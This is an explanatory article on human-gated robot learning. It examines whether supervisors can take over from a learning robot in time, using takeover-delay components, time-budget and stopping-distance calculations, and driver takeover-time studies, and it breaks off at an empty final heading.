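# Human reaction time and the feasibility of timely takeover in supervised robot learning

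## How human-gated robot learning works and what it assumes about the supervisor

In human-gated robot learning, a robot attempts a task on its own while a human supervisor watches. If the supervisor sees something going wrong, they take control, steer the robot back to a good position and let it continue. The recorded correction becomes training data. The technique grew out of imitation learning, in which a robot learns by copying examples, and engineers have used it on cars and robot arms. It works only if the supervisor notices trouble and acts on it soon enough.

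If the supervisor takes over too late, the robot may crash. Even if a last-moment takeover prevents the crash, it may teach the robot badly, because it demonstrates how to escape trouble but not how to avoid it.

### Why a robot that only copies drifts off course

The simplest form of imitation learning is behavioural cloning. A person performs the task many times while a computer records the sensor readings and the person's actions. A learning program then fits a policy, a rule that turns each observation into an action, to match the person's actions as closely as possible.

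A policy's actions determine what it observes next, so one error can lead to another, unlike in a program that labels unrelated photographs. A car that steers slightly too far left sees the road from a position the human driver never occupied. It has no example to copy there, so its next error is likely to be larger and carry it even further off course. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) uses the usual terms "covariate shift" for the move into states that the demonstrations rarely or never covered and "compounding errors" for the growing deviation.

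*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) shows how badly a policy's mistakes can compound. If a policy errs with probability ε in the states an expert visits, and the task lasts T steps, the expected number of mistakes over the task is on the order of T²ε in the worst case. With an error rate of 1% and a task of 100 steps, the policy would make about one mistake per run if mistakes had no effect on what came next. The worst-case figure is 100, or a mistake at every step.

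Ross and colleagues saw the effect in two video games. In a kart race on a track floating in space, the cloned policy kept falling off, and more laps of demonstration did not help because the expert's laps were nearly all alike and contained few recoveries to copy. In Super Mario Bros., the expert, a planning program, always jumped over obstacles from some distance away, but the cloned player often got stuck pressed against one.

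Their remedy was DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation. The learner, a partly trained policy, runs the task, and for every state it visits, the expert supplies the action they would have taken there. The program adds these state-action pairs to all the earlier data, trains a new policy on the whole set, and repeats. After 15 rounds, the kart never fell off the track.

The theory behind DAgger replaces T²ε with roughly uTε, where ε is now the error rate in the states the learner visits. The factor u is the most that one wrong action can add to the loss over the rest of the task if the expert takes over straight afterwards. If the expert can get things back to normal within a few steps, u is a small constant, but otherwise it can grow as large as T, and the guarantee is then no better than the one for plain copying. The guarantee therefore depends on the expert's ability to recover from the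 learner's mistakes. The kart game put the kart back in the middle of the track after each fall, so the expert did not have to recover it, but a real car has no such reset.

### Giving the person the switch

DAgger suits an expert that is a computer program, but people find it awkward. In its pure form, the learner always controls the robot and the system only records the human's corrections, so the human has to guess what each one would have done. Laskey, Chuck and colleagues (2016), in *Comparing Human-Centric and Robot-Centric Sampling for Robot Deep Learning from Demonstrations*, had ten people teach a robot to separate one object from a cluster, once by demonstrating the task by remote control and once by labelling the robot's own attempts afterwards. With 60 recorded runs, policies trained on the demonstrations succeeded 60% of the time, compared with 40% for policies trained on the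 DAgger-style labels. The pilot was small, but participants struggled with labelling after the fact.

Another version of DAgger chooses randomly at each time step, with weighted odds, whether to send the human's action or the learner's to the motors. In *HG-DAgger*, Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018) argued that a driver experiences this switching as lag in the controls, and that people respond to lag by overcorrecting or changing how they drive. The switching also gives a half-trained policy partial control of a real vehicle.

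Their alternative, Human-Gated DAgger, lets the supervisor decide when to take control and when to give it back, with no interference in between. (Under robot gating, by contrast, the robot decides when to ask for help.) The formal description is short. Let x be the full state of the robot and its surroundings. Let P be the permitted set, the states in which the supervisor is content to let the learner act. The gate is

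g(x) = 1 if x lies outside P, and g(x) = 0 if x lies inside P.

The action that the robot carries out is then

π(x) = g(x) · H(x) + (1 − g(x)) · L(o),

where H(x) is the supervisor's action and L(o) is the learner's. The learner acts on an observation o, which is poorer than x because a person has sources of information that the learner's sensors do not supply. As g is always 0 or 1, one of the two terms vanishes and either the supervisor or the learner has complete control. The rule for new training data is

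D = { (o, H(x)) : g(x) = 1 },

so the dataset grows only while the supervisor is in charge.

One training round for a car might go like this. The learner drives and begins to drift towards the edge of the road. The supervisor sees the drift and turns the steering wheel, which transfers control. For the next few seconds the computer stores each observation together with the supervisor's steering and speed. Once the car is safely back in its lane, the supervisor presses a button and the learner drives on. After several such drives the program adds the new pairs to everything gathered so far, the original demonstrations included, and trains the next policy on the lot. (The program also logs the learner's own uncertainty at each takeover and derives a risk threshold from it.)

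Human gating is used today to train robot arms. The Meituan Robotics Team (2026) used it in *Meituan-Robotics-0* for placing lettered blocks, folding garments and plugging in Ethernet cables, with an operator stepping in when the robot stalled, made an error or moved unsafely. *DeMaVLA* (2026) describes a similar procedure for a robot that folds several categories of clothing.

### Bringing a learner back is different from keeping it out

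Read literally, the formula transfers control to the supervisor the instant the state leaves P. In the accompanying text, however, the learner acts until the supervisor observes that it has entered an unsafe region and takes over. Observing this and moving a hand or foot both take time, so the learner is still driving for a period when g(x) should equal 1.

This kind of gating therefore brings a learner back from states that the supervisor judges unsafe, but does not keep it from entering them. Whether anyone gets hurt also depends on whether the state at takeover is recoverable, meaning that the supervisor can still avoid harm from there. The formula leaves out this property, which cannot be judged from the robot's position alone. Kelly and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that some points on clear road already lie within the "region of inevitable collision". Gao, Gautam and colleagues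 (2026), in *Physical AI*, give the robotic equivalent, a machine that is inside its position limit but moving too fast to stop before crossing it.

A supervisor can leave a safety margin by defining the permitted set narrowly, for instance by treating a car half a metre off its line as already out of bounds. Crossing that boundary is harmless in itself, but the narrower limit leads to more takeovers and fewer chances to find out whether the learner can correct small errors without help. A supervisor can also intervene when they predict harm. In the training procedure of *ALOE* (2026), the person watching a robot handle a phone steps in when a drop or other damage is imminent. This comes closer to preventing harm, but only if the person can recognise a drop before it happens.

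In *RoG-DAgger* (2026), the supervisor is an automated driving program that estimates when a collision will become unavoidable. A human supervisor has to judge this by eye. When the program predicts a collision, it first simulates whether normal braking would avoid it. If so, the learner keeps control. Otherwise, the program looks for a collision-free maneuver and takes over near the estimated point of no return, while such a maneuver still exists. In the few cases where it finds none, it brakes as hard as it can.

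The delay also affects what the learner is taught. Under the data rule, the computer stores no corrections from the time the learner leaves P until the supervisor takes control, even though a small correction would have been enough in those states. Zhu, Meger and Dudek (2026), in *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions*, give the example of a robot that veers off its path and a supervisor who steps in just before it hits a tree. The robot is taught to avoid trees but may not be taught to stay on the path. They also point out that earlier work on imperfect supervisors mostly studied people who choose wrong actions and assumed that people intervene immediately.

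With hindsight, the gate can be placed much more exactly. For an HG-DAgger experiment in *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026), an annotator marked the first time step in each failed run at which the policy deviated in a way that ultimately caused the failure, which is about where the gate as written should switch. The annotator knew how each run had ended, unlike a supervisor watching live.

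### The 2018 driving experiment

Kelly and colleagues tested their method on a car that had to weave between stationary cars, placed about 30 metres apart in randomly chosen lanes of a two-lane, one-way road. All the policies started from the same behavioural cloning on 10,000 recorded expert actions, or labels. Behavioural cloning, DAgger and HG-DAgger then each added about 2,000 labels per round for five more rounds. HG-DAgger added fewer in its last round because the learner was by then avoiding unsafe regions without help.

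In simulation, the HG-DAgger policies improved faster and more steadily than the others, as measured by collisions and road departures per metre. DAgger's results became unstable in the later rounds, when the learner was in control more of the time. The paper's hypothesis is that perceived lag was making the human's labels worse.

They also trained and tested policies on a real car, but their precautions affect how the results can be interpreted. The obstacles were simulated, and a safety driver monitored the car at all times, ready to handle hazards on the physical road. A different person, who could see the obstacles, supervised the learner through an auxiliary steering wheel and pedals. If this supervisor took over late, the car would at worst have driven through a virtual car.

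On five obstacle layouts, the HG-DAgger policy had no collisions and no road departures. The DAgger policy had one of each, and the cloned policy had one collision and six departures. The published rates imply that the DAgger and cloned policies each drove about a kilometre. If the HG-DAgger policy drove a similar distance and its true collision rate was one per kilometre, it would still have had a better than one-in-three chance of having no collisions. Kelly and colleagues treated the on-vehicle figures only as a reason for further testing.

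Even a much larger test of this design would not show whether supervisors can take over in time. The collision and departure rates measure how trained policies drive by themselves, not how often the learner became unsafe during training or how often the supervisor caught it in time. The paper addresses this only in a footnote, which rules the method out for settings where the human expert "cannot quickly identify and react to unsafe situations" but gives no number for "quickly".

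### What "quickly" has to mean

Researchers who measure how quickly people take over use their terms inconsistently. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, reviewed 100 articles on drivers taking over from automated cars and found that what one study calls takeover time another calls takeover reaction time. Reaction time runs from a visible or audible cue to the start of the person's response, whereas takeover time runs from a request or a critical event to the person's first controlling input. Liang and colleagues count only conscious inputs, which excludes putting one's hands back on the wheel. Experimenters generally detect these inputs as a turn of the steering wheel by more than 2 degrees or a press on the brake pedal beyond 10%.

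The supervisor must take over within the time budget, which runs from the first cue of trouble until recovery is no longer possible. That point comes before the crash. Suppose that at the first cue, a robot arm moving at a steady speed is two seconds from hitting a shelf, and it needs the last quarter of the distance to stop. The supervisor then has one and a half seconds to take over.

A takeover can be late in two ways. It can come after the time budget has run out, when harm is no longer avoidable, or after the learner has made errors it should have been taught to avoid. The rescue just short of the tree is late only in the second way.

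In the cars that Liang and colleagues reviewed, the automation issues a takeover request when it reaches its limits, which gives the driver a signal to respond to. A supervisor in human gating often faces silent failures, which trigger no alarm or request. For example, Gao and colleagues mention a robot that grasps the wrong cup. Its sensor data may be current and its hardware working, so system health monitors may not raise an alarm. The time budget still starts at the first visible cue, whether or not the supervisor has seen it.

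## Calculating whether a takeover can come in time

A takeover can succeed only if the delay between the first cue of trouble and the robot's response to the supervisor's control is shorter than the time budget. The delay depends on the person and the equipment, while the time budget depends on the robot, its speed and its surroundings. Engineers can estimate both, at least roughly, before switching the robot on.

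### From the first cue to the robot's response

Call the total delay T. Suppose that the supervisor watches the robot through a camera and controls it remotely. When the robot starts to go wrong, the image first has to reach the screen. The supervisor then has to notice the problem, decide to intervene and move a hand or foot. The command travels to the robot, which may still have some of the learner's actions waiting in a queue, and the motors or brakes take a moment to respond. So

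T = video link + detecting + deciding + moving + control link + machine response.

A supervisor who sits in the car or stands beside the arm has no video delay. Liang and colleagues describe a driver's takeover as a set of overlapping intervals, and a robot supervisor may likewise reach for the controls while still deciding what to do. Adding up separate measurements of each stage can therefore overstate T. Using a driver's takeover time as T understates it, because takeover time ends at the first controlling input and leaves out what the machine does afterwards.

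Braking can count towards T or the recovery, but not both. Here T ends when the robot begins to carry out the supervisor's command, so it includes any lag before the brakes engage. The time spent slowing down counts towards the recovery and reduces the time available.

### Video and control links

Video delay is the time between a change in front of the camera and its appearance on the screen. Lv, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *TeleMultiStream*, measured it by filming a panel of timed lights together with the panel's image in a virtual-reality (VR) headset. Over a wired local network, the lowest median delay was 60 ms with one camera, while medians with three cameras ranged from 66 to 116 ms, depending on resolution and encoding. A very high-resolution camera had a median delay of 280 ms, and its slowest reading was 355 ms. Each median excludes outliers because it covers only the narrowest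 band that held at least 80% of the readings. The operator's movement data took less than 2 ms to travel the other way.

Video can reach the operator late even over a fast network. Video from the remotely operated android in *Cybernetic Android Avatar "Yui"* (2026) took an average of 0.45 s to reach the operator's screen, although a network round trip took only about 0.04 s. Nearly all of the delay must have come from the equipment at either end.

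The control link's delay is the time between the operator's movement and the robot's. *ExtremControl* (2026) reports 54 ms for a humanoid robot that copies a person wearing wired motion-capture equipment, and 64 ms with wireless VR. It estimates delays of about 178 ms to more than 700 ms for ten earlier humanoid systems, based on their published videos. *Teleopit* (2026) reports 50 to 150 ms for a humanoid over Wi-Fi, and *Digital Twin-Driven VR Teleoperation with Multi-View Spatial Perception for Surgical Robots* (2026) reports 59.7 ms.

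Some of the delay is easy to overlook. The Maniformer Real-World Manipulation Team (2026), in *Hidden Variables Behind Real-Robot Data Quality*, found that a filter for smoothing the operator's movements could take less than 0.01 ms to compute and still make the robot lag by more than 200 ms at some movement frequencies. The team therefore recommends timing the robot's actual motion instead of the software. Its formula for the full loop, from the operator's command to the picture of the result, is

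total = command link + processing + slowest body part needed + video link.

If the supervisor can only pull an arm clear by moving the robot's wheeled base as well, the base sets the pace.

A fast video link and a fast control link together add about 0.13 s to a remote supervisor's response time. If the android's 0.45 s video delay were combined with an equal control delay, which is within the range of the older humanoid systems, the links would add 0.9 s to the time the supervisor needs to notice, decide and move.

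### Queued actions and stopping time

Many current robot policies plan several movements at once. A vision-language-action (VLA) model turns camera images and a written instruction into robot actions, commonly in short sequences called action chunks. *VLALagBench* (2026) distinguishes the chunk size (the number of actions the model predicts) from the execution horizon (the number the robot carries out before it switches to a newer chunk).

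Chunks help make up for slow models. According to *Neuro Inspired Robotics* (2026), one pass through a VLA model takes 50 to 300 ms, while the robot's joints need new targets at least 50 times a second. The robot therefore works through one chunk, lasting 0.5 to 2 s, while the model computes the next. But the scene may have changed by the time the new chunk is ready, as *FASTER* (2026) explains.

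*Leave No Observation Behind* (2025) calculates that if the model needs d steps to compute a chunk and the robot executes e steps of each one, every action is based on an image between d and d + e steps old. In *DynamicVLA* (2026), d is about six on a single graphics card. At 20 actions per second and with e = 8, a robot with that delay would be acting on images 0.3 to 0.7 s old. A supervisor who sees a hazard appear mid-chunk cannot expect the learner to respond until a later chunk.

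The rest of the chunk may also still be in the queue when the supervisor takes over. If the software deletes it, the queue adds almost nothing to T. *HELP* (Zhai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which two people supervise twelve robots. One walks the floor and presses a key when a robot needs help. That robot's computer immediately discards the queued actions and goes into standby until the second operator's VR equipment has connected and they can steer. Standby is usually enough to prevent harm when an arm is holding still above a table, so the wait does not matter much there, but a car at speed would need someone to steer it during the wait.

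A takeover would be slower if the software finished its queued actions first. In *FluentAct* (2026), the robot is committed to eight commands while the model prepares the next chunk. The median time from requesting a chunk to executing its first command was 153 ms, but this handoff between chunks involves no person. A supervisor's command that had to wait behind eight others would be delayed by 0.16 s at 50 commands per second and by 0.8 s at ten.

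Stopping an industrial arm can take less time than that. For a UR5, a common small robot arm, *Distributed Virtual Model Control for Scalable Human-Robot Collaboration in Shared Workspace* (2026) uses a stopping time of 0.15 s from medium speed, taken from the manufacturer's datasheet. It also assumes the controller needs 0.08 s to react.

### The time budget

Let R be the set of recoverable states and x the state at the first cue. The time budget is then

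B(x) = the largest t for which the state t seconds after x is still in R.

Once the state has left R, it cannot return. If the learner's actions could bring it back, the supervisor could have taken the same actions, so the state would have been recoverable. When the harm is a collision, roboticists call the states outside R inevitable collision states.

The supervisor gains control T seconds after the first cue. If T is longer than B(x), the state is already outside R and no amount of skill will help. If T is shorter, a way out still exists, but the supervisor has to find it and carry it out. A takeover therefore succeeds only if

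T < B(x), and the supervisor then performs the recovery.

Traffic researchers use a measure similar to B(x). *Criticality Metrics for Automated Driving* (2021), a review of ways to measure how dangerous a traffic situation is, defines the time to maneuver as the latest moment at which a given maneuver, such as braking or steering, still avoids a collision. The time to react is the longest of these times over a set of maneuvers. If braking would work for another 0.5 s and steering for another 0.9 s, the time to react is 0.9 s, but a supervisor whose instinct is to brake has only 0.5 s. If a maneuver can no longer avoid the collision, its time is minus infinity.

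A slow link also makes the recovery harder. In a simulation by the Maniformer team, operators steered a robot's hand to targets of different sizes while the experimenters added delay to the controls. With a 2 cm target, an extra 200 ms of delay raised the average time from about 13 to 26 s, and an extra 800 ms raised it to about 62 s, though there were only ten trials per condition. The operators overshot, waited for the picture to catch up and then corrected themselves, but a rescue may leave no room to overshoot.

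Delay also makes the training data harder to interpret. A learner that takes 10 to 50 actions per second takes another 8 to 40 during a delay of 0.8 s. Zhu and colleagues note that the longer the delay, the harder it is to determine which actions made the takeover necessary.

### An arm approaching a shelf

Suppose that a robot arm is moving towards a shelf at speed v. It travels a distance vT before it responds to the supervisor, then brakes with deceleration a, which takes another v²/(2a). The distance it needs is

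d = vT + v²/(2a).

*Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions* (2026) also models a stopping robot as moving at constant speed during the reaction time and then braking uniformly.

If the brakes engage after T = 0.8 s and then slow the arm at a = 5 m/s² (both illustrative values), an arm moving at 1 m/s travels 0.80 m before braking and 0.10 m while braking, so it needs 0.90 m to stop. At 0.25 m/s it needs 0.21 m, almost all of it covered before the brakes engage.

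The same sum gives a time budget. If the shelf is a distance D away at the first cue, then

B = D/v − v/(2a).

With the shelf half a metre away, the supervisor has 0.4 s to take over at 1 m/s and just under 2 s at 0.25 m/s. A delay of 0.8 s is therefore short enough only at the lower speed.

Cutting the delay helps more than braking harder. At 1 m/s, a delay 0.2 s shorter reduces the stopping distance by 20 cm, whereas doubling the deceleration reduces it by only 5 cm. If the software let half a second of queued actions run after the takeover, the arm would travel another 50 cm.

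### Allowing for everything the learner might do

The calculation for the arm assumes that the learner keeps a constant speed, but a half-trained policy might speed up or swerve unpredictably. To be sure of taking over in time, the supervisor has to allow for everything the learner could do within T.

Control theory has a name for this range of possibilities. In *Reachable Set Approach to Collision Avoidance for UAVs* (2015), which deals with drones, the reachable set is the set of all states that a system can be in at a given time, whatever the controls and disturbances. The reachable tube is the union of these sets over an interval. Write Reach(x, T) for the tube that starts at x and covers the next T seconds. The safe gate is then

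let the learner act only while every state in Reach(x, T) lies in R.

Suppose x is the state that prompts the supervisor to act. Control changes hands T seconds later, in some state within Reach(x, T). If all of Reach(x, T) lies in R, the supervisor can recover from that state no matter what the learner did in the meantime. If any of it lies outside R, some course of action by the learner would make harm unavoidable before the supervisor gains control.

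In human gating, the permitted set P may therefore contain only states that pass the test, and the supervisor must start to respond as soon as the learner reaches the edge of P. With no delay, the test requires only that x itself be recoverable. P has to shrink as T grows or as the learner becomes less predictable.

In close work, there may not be enough distance for a timely takeover. An arm moving at 0.25 m/s within 10 cm of a fragile object never has the 21 cm it needs under the earlier assumptions. In such tasks, contact has to be harmless. *Reactive and Safety-Aware Path Replanning for Collaborative Applications* (2025) explains that one method in ISO/TS 15066, a specification for robots that work alongside people, permits a moving robot to touch a person if the energy transferred stays below a limit.

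Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of rules for self-driving cars, applies similar worst-case reasoning to one car following another. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) calls the gap between them safe if the rear car would avoid a collision under the following conditions. The front car brakes as hard as it can. The rear car accelerates as hard as it can for a response time ρ and only then brakes. The gap has to be larger than

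vρ + ½cρ² + (v + cρ)²/(2b) − w²/(2m),

or larger than zero if the result is negative. Here v and w are the speeds of the rear and front cars, c is the rear car's greatest acceleration, b is the braking it can be relied on to deliver, and m is the front car's hardest braking. The first two terms give the distance the rear car covers while it has yet to respond, the third its braking distance from the higher speed it has reached, and the last the front car's braking distance.

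*Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022), an introduction to the rules, explains that they don't restrict the rear car's behaviour during the response time, so the formula has to assume that the car accelerates as hard as it can. With a stationary obstacle and no acceleration, the formula reduces to the one for the arm. If the learner could accelerate the arm at 1 m/s² during the 0.8 s delay, the distance required at 1 m/s would rise from 0.90 m to 1.44 m.

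### Safety distances in factories

Factory engineers deal with the reverse situation, in which a person approaches a dangerous machine and the machine has to stop before they reach it. The relevant standard is ISO 13855. Its current edition, ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2024), replaced the 2010 version and added a calculation for mobile machinery. Pilz's *Safety standard EN ISO 13855 for the positioning of safeguards*, a guide from a maker of safety equipment, gives the basic formula for the distance between a safeguard and the hazard:

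S = K × T + D + Z.

K is the person's approach speed, 2 m/s for an arm or hand and 1.6 m/s for someone walking. D (written DDS in the guide) allows for how far someone can reach past the safeguard, and Z allows for factors such as measurement error and weakening brakes. If the machine stops 0.2 s after someone reaches through a light curtain, a safeguard that detects a broken beam, K × T is 0.4 m. If the hazard moves, the formula has an extra term for the distance it travels.

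Unlike the T used for takeovers, the T in ISO 13855 includes the machine's full stopping time. It also excludes human reaction time, because the light curtain triggers the stop. Engineers measure this T ten times and use the highest reading.

The example in *Distributed Virtual Model Control for Scalable Human-Robot Collaboration in Shared Workspace*, which follows a related formula from ISO/TS 15066, can show how much distance a human reaction would add. A person's hand approaches at 0.8 m/s while the arm moves towards it at 0.3 m/s, and the allowances total 0.12 m. With the controller's reaction time of 0.08 s and uniform braking over 0.15 s, the two must stay about 0.35 m apart. If the arm relied instead on a supervisor with a delay of 0.8 s, they would have to stay about 1.14 m apart.

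A computer can also keep updating the distance. In *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (2026), the safety system recalculates a stop zone around each part of the arm every 0.1 s, enlarging it as the arm speeds up. The system added 11% to production time compared with running without safety stops. A human supervisor has to judge the equivalent distance by eye.

### A car drifting out of its lane

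The test road used by Kelly and colleagues, which had lanes 3 m wide, allows a similar estimate for steering. In one set of simulations, the cars started at 4 to 5 m/s and pointed up to 15 degrees from the road's direction. A car counted as off the road when its centre of mass crossed the edge.

Suppose that a car is in the middle of its lane, 1.5 m from the edge of the road, and the learner drives straight ahead at 5 m/s with a heading error of θ. The car moves sideways at 5 sin θ metres per second, so its centre reaches the edge after

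t = 1.5 / (5 sin θ).

That is about 1.2 s at 15 degrees and 3.4 s at 5 degrees.

Neither figure includes time for recovery. The supervisor has to steer the car through a curve to straighten it, and the car keeps moving sideways until it is parallel to the road. On a curve of radius r, it moves sideways by r(1 − cos θ). If the car can turn with a sideways acceleration of 3 m/s² (another illustrative figure), r is 8.3 m, and the car needs 0.28 m of sideways room at 15 degrees and 0.03 m at 5 degrees. The time budget falls to about 0.9 s at 15 degrees but is still about 3.4 s at 5 degrees.

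The front corner of the car reaches the edge of the road before its centre does. The cars were 4 m long and 1.5 m wide, so the corner reaches the edge after 0.2 s at 15 degrees and after 1.3 s at 5 degrees. If there were a wall at the edge, the human would have to take over and steer away within these times. *ExtremControl* puts human reaction time at roughly 0.2 s, which would leave no time to turn the wheel at 15 degrees.

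### Why averages mislead

So far T has been a single number, but a person's delay varies from one takeover to the next. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety uses a maximum response time, which engineers can enforce on a computer but not on a person. The average delay is easier to obtain, but using it for T can make a supervisor look much safer than they are.

Suppose that the delay has a mean of 1.0 s and a standard deviation of 0.5 s. Suppose also that it follows a log-normal distribution, which is lopsided, with no negative values and a long tail of slow responses. These inputs are illustrative. The logarithm of T then has variance σ² = ln(1 + 0.5²/1.0²) = 0.223 and mean μ = −σ²/2 = −0.112. The chance of missing a budget of 2 s is

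1 − Φ((ln 2 − μ)/σ) = 1 − Φ(1.70) ≈ 4.4%,

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The average response takes only half of the available time, yet about nine takeovers in 200 come too late. The same calculation for other budgets gives:

| Time budget | Takeovers that come too late | Expected number in 200 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 s | 41% | 81 |
| 1.5 s | 14% | 27 |
| 2.0 s | 4.4% | 9 |
| 3.0 s | 0.5% | 1 |
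| 4.6 s | 0.03% | 0.05 |

To have a 95% chance that none of 200 takeovers is late, the supervisor would need a time budget of about 4.6 s, more than four times the average delay. On the test road, the same supervisor would be too late for 46% of the 15-degree drifts but for only about one in 400 of the 5-degree drifts.

The results depend heavily on the shape of the tail. A normal distribution with the same mean and standard deviation would about halve the chance of missing a 2 s budget, to 2.3%, and reduce the chance of missing a 3 s budget from 0.5% to 0.003%. An experiment with a few dozen participants can estimate the mean quite well and still reveal little about responses this slow.

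Time budgets also vary. If they too followed a log-normal distribution, with a mean of 2 s and a standard deviation of 1 s, and were independent of the supervisor's delay, the share of late takeovers would rise from 4.4% to about 15%. Most of the additional late takeovers would occur in situations that allowed much less than 2 s.

Equipment delays also vary. In *Effects of Locomotion and Viewpoint Control on Immersive Robot Telepresence* (2026), a command to the robot typically took 9 ms to be acknowledged, but the 95th percentile was 36 ms, four times as long. Delays this short hardly matter, but a video link with a typical delay of 280 ms and the same relative spread would sometimes take more than a second.

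All these figures assume that the supervisor notices every problem. If they miss one altogether, no budget is long enough.

### What the calculation leaves out

The model applies to a supervisor who waits for a cue and then responds. A supervisor who knows the robot well may act sooner. Zhai and colleagues report that the operator on the floor learns when a policy is likely to fail after watching it for long periods. Someone who expects a fumble at a particular step can have a finger on the key before it happens, which removes most of the time needed to decide and move. They may take over before anything visibly goes wrong, in which case T is zero or negative.

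A supervisor who can extrapolate a robot's path has more time than the formula for T gives. Experiments with robots illustrate the value of prediction. In *Intercepting the Future* (Syed, Jakobsson and colleagues, 2026), a robot arm tried to catch objects fired from a launcher 2 m away. The system, which needed 171 ms per action step, predicted where the object would be and caught 19 out of 30, while all the systems it was compared with caught none. In simulation, policies without explicit prediction most often failed by closing the gripper where the object had been.

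The first cue is also hard to identify when trouble develops gradually. A car that is 1 degree off course at 5 m/s takes about 17 s to drift 1.5 m. If the supervisor can recognise the drift only once the car is 0.5 m off its line, nearly 6 s have already passed. Timing can start either when the drift begins or when it becomes recognisable. The choice changes T and B by the same amount, so it doesn't affect whether the takeover comes in time. But comparing T from an experiment with a sudden alarm to a budget that starts when the drift begins would be a mistake.

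A machine that learns from a supervisor does not automatically learn to act early. Zhai and colleagues also train a model to predict when a takeover is needed, using the robot's observation at the moment the floor operator gives the command as an example of when to intervene. The model can learn to anticipate failures if the operator did, but if the operator was 0.8 s late, the example shows the scene 0.8 s after the takeover was needed.

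## Driving experiments on takeover time

Most measurements of how long people need to notice trouble, decide and act come from experiments on drivers of automated cars, nearly all in simulators. Unlike robot supervisors, many of these drivers were reading or playing a game when the trouble began, and most heard an alarm. The experiments still show what makes people faster or slower, and some show how often people fail to act.

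### A typical simulator experiment

Researchers classify automated cars on a scale from the engineering body SAE International. At Level 2, the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver has to watch the road throughout. At Level 3, the driver may look away until the car issues a takeover request. Human gating is closer to Level 2.

*Takeover performance evaluation using driving simulation* (Soares, Lobo and colleagues, 2021) reviews 36 simulator studies. Most began with a few minutes of practice at switching between manual and automated driving. The car then drove itself until it met a situation it could not handle. While it drove, participants usually did something else, most often playing a game.

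In *What determines the take-over time?* (Zeeb, Buchner and Schrauf, 2015), 89 drivers sat in a real car body on a moving platform, surrounded by a projected motorway. The car followed an SUV at 120 km/h while the drivers worked on a visual task. Two easy takeovers, each with a 12 s warning, got them used to the system. After about 26 minutes of automated driving, the SUV swerved around a broken-down vehicle at the last moment. An alarm sounded and the car began to brake gently, leaving 4.9 to 6.6 s before a collision. A line of passing cars blocked the other lane, so the driver had to brake.

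When there is no takeover request, experimenters measure takeover time from the moment the danger becomes visible, which they know because the simulator produces the danger on cue. This time includes how long the driver takes to notice the danger. Drivers who never respond have no takeover time, so the average excludes them.

### How long takeovers take

Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants. The studies supplied 520 mean or median takeover times, one for each group or condition. The average was 2.72 s, and the individual values ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 s. An average over such different conditions is of little use as a forecast, so the more useful results are the comparisons between conditions within the same study:

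| Comparison | Change in mean takeover time |
|---|---|
| Long time budget instead of a short one | +1.35 s |
| Handheld device in use | +1.33 s |
| Eyes closed instead of alert with no task* | +1.19 s |
| Other traffic around the car* | +0.49 s |
| Hands-free visual task instead of no task | +0.29 s |
| Request that the driver could anticipate* | −0.54 s |
| Request instead of no request | −0.58 s |
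| Second takeover instead of the first | −1.00 s |
| Sound or vibration instead of a visual-only request* | −1.41 s |

The rows with an asterisk rest on five or fewer studies.

The large effect of a handheld device suggests that occupying the driver's hands delays takeover more than occupying their eyes, because the driver has to put the device down and reach for the wheel. *Non-driving-related tasks and drivers’ takeover time* (2024), a meta-analysis of 42 papers, similarly found that tasks that occupied the eyes and mind lengthened takeover time, and tasks that also occupied the hands lengthened it more.

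Practice made a difference of a full second in the simulators, but it may matter less on the road. In *Driver response to take-over requests in real traffic*, Pipkorn, Tivesten and colleagues found that drivers' responses depended more on where they were looking when the request came than on how many requests they had already had.

Comparing different studies with each other can give the opposite answer to a comparison within one study. Across all 520 values, the average was 2.40 s without a request and 2.75 s with one, as though requests slowed people down. But experiments with requests more often used Level 3 automation, gave drivers a side task and allowed them more time. To separate these influences, Zhang and colleagues fitted a statistical model to all the data at once. Leaving out the terms for missing information, it predicts the mean takeover time M, in seconds, as

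ln M = 1.062 + 0.285A − 0.213S − 0.180V + 0.098E + 0.231H + 0.182R − u.

Each capital letter on the right is 1 if its condition holds and 0 otherwise. A stands for automation at Level 3 or above, S for a request with sound, V for a request with vibration, E for a visual side task, H for a handheld device and R for other road users the driver must take into account. The last term, u, is 0.466 if the situation is highly urgent, for example with a collision no more than 8 s away, 0.219 if it is moderately urgent and 0 otherwise. Because the model uses logarithms, each condition multiplies the time by a fixed factor. A handheld device makes the time 26% longer, and high urgency makes it 37% shorter than low urgency.

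Drivers within a group also differ. The mean and standard deviation of takeover time rise together, with a correlation of 0.82, so conditions that slow people down also make them less predictable. In the examples Liang and colleagues list, the standard deviation ranges from about a quarter to three-fifths of the mean. They also note that the distributions are typically skewed to the right, like a log-normal. Zhang and colleagues warn that crashes depend on the slowest takeovers and that their analysis of means cannot be used to set a safe time budget.

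### Why people take longer when they have longer

The extremes of the range come from very different tasks. In one experiment that Zhang and colleagues cite, participants had to brake when a conspicuous red stop sign appeared, and took 0.87 s on average. In another, the car announced the takeover with a 60 s countdown, and participants took 19.8 s. They could presumably have acted much sooner but had no reason to.

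Zhang and colleagues explain this with a distinction from earlier braking research between how fast drivers can respond and how fast they are motivated to respond. Drivers with time to spare check the mirrors, work out what is happening and adjust their seating position before they take over. This may also be why the analysis found no clear effect of age, although reactions slow as people get older. Older drivers may make up for slower reactions by being more cautious.

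Drivers given more time to take over use only part of it. In one study in Liang and colleagues' review, the time budgets were 3, 7, 11 and 15 s, and the mean takeover times were 2.07, 2.98, 3.47 and 3.08 s, respectively. The time left after the average driver's first input grew from 0.9 s to 11.9 s. A slow takeover in an experiment with a long time budget is thus weak evidence that people would be too slow in an emergency.

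People take over faster when they have less time, so a calculation that treats takeover time and time budget as independent will overstate the number of late takeovers. However, people only speed up if they recognise the urgency.

Fast responses can also be unsafe. Several studies in Zhang and colleagues' review found that drivers under time pressure braked or steered dangerously hard. A short takeover time can therefore indicate an emergency rather than a capable driver.

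### How much time to allow

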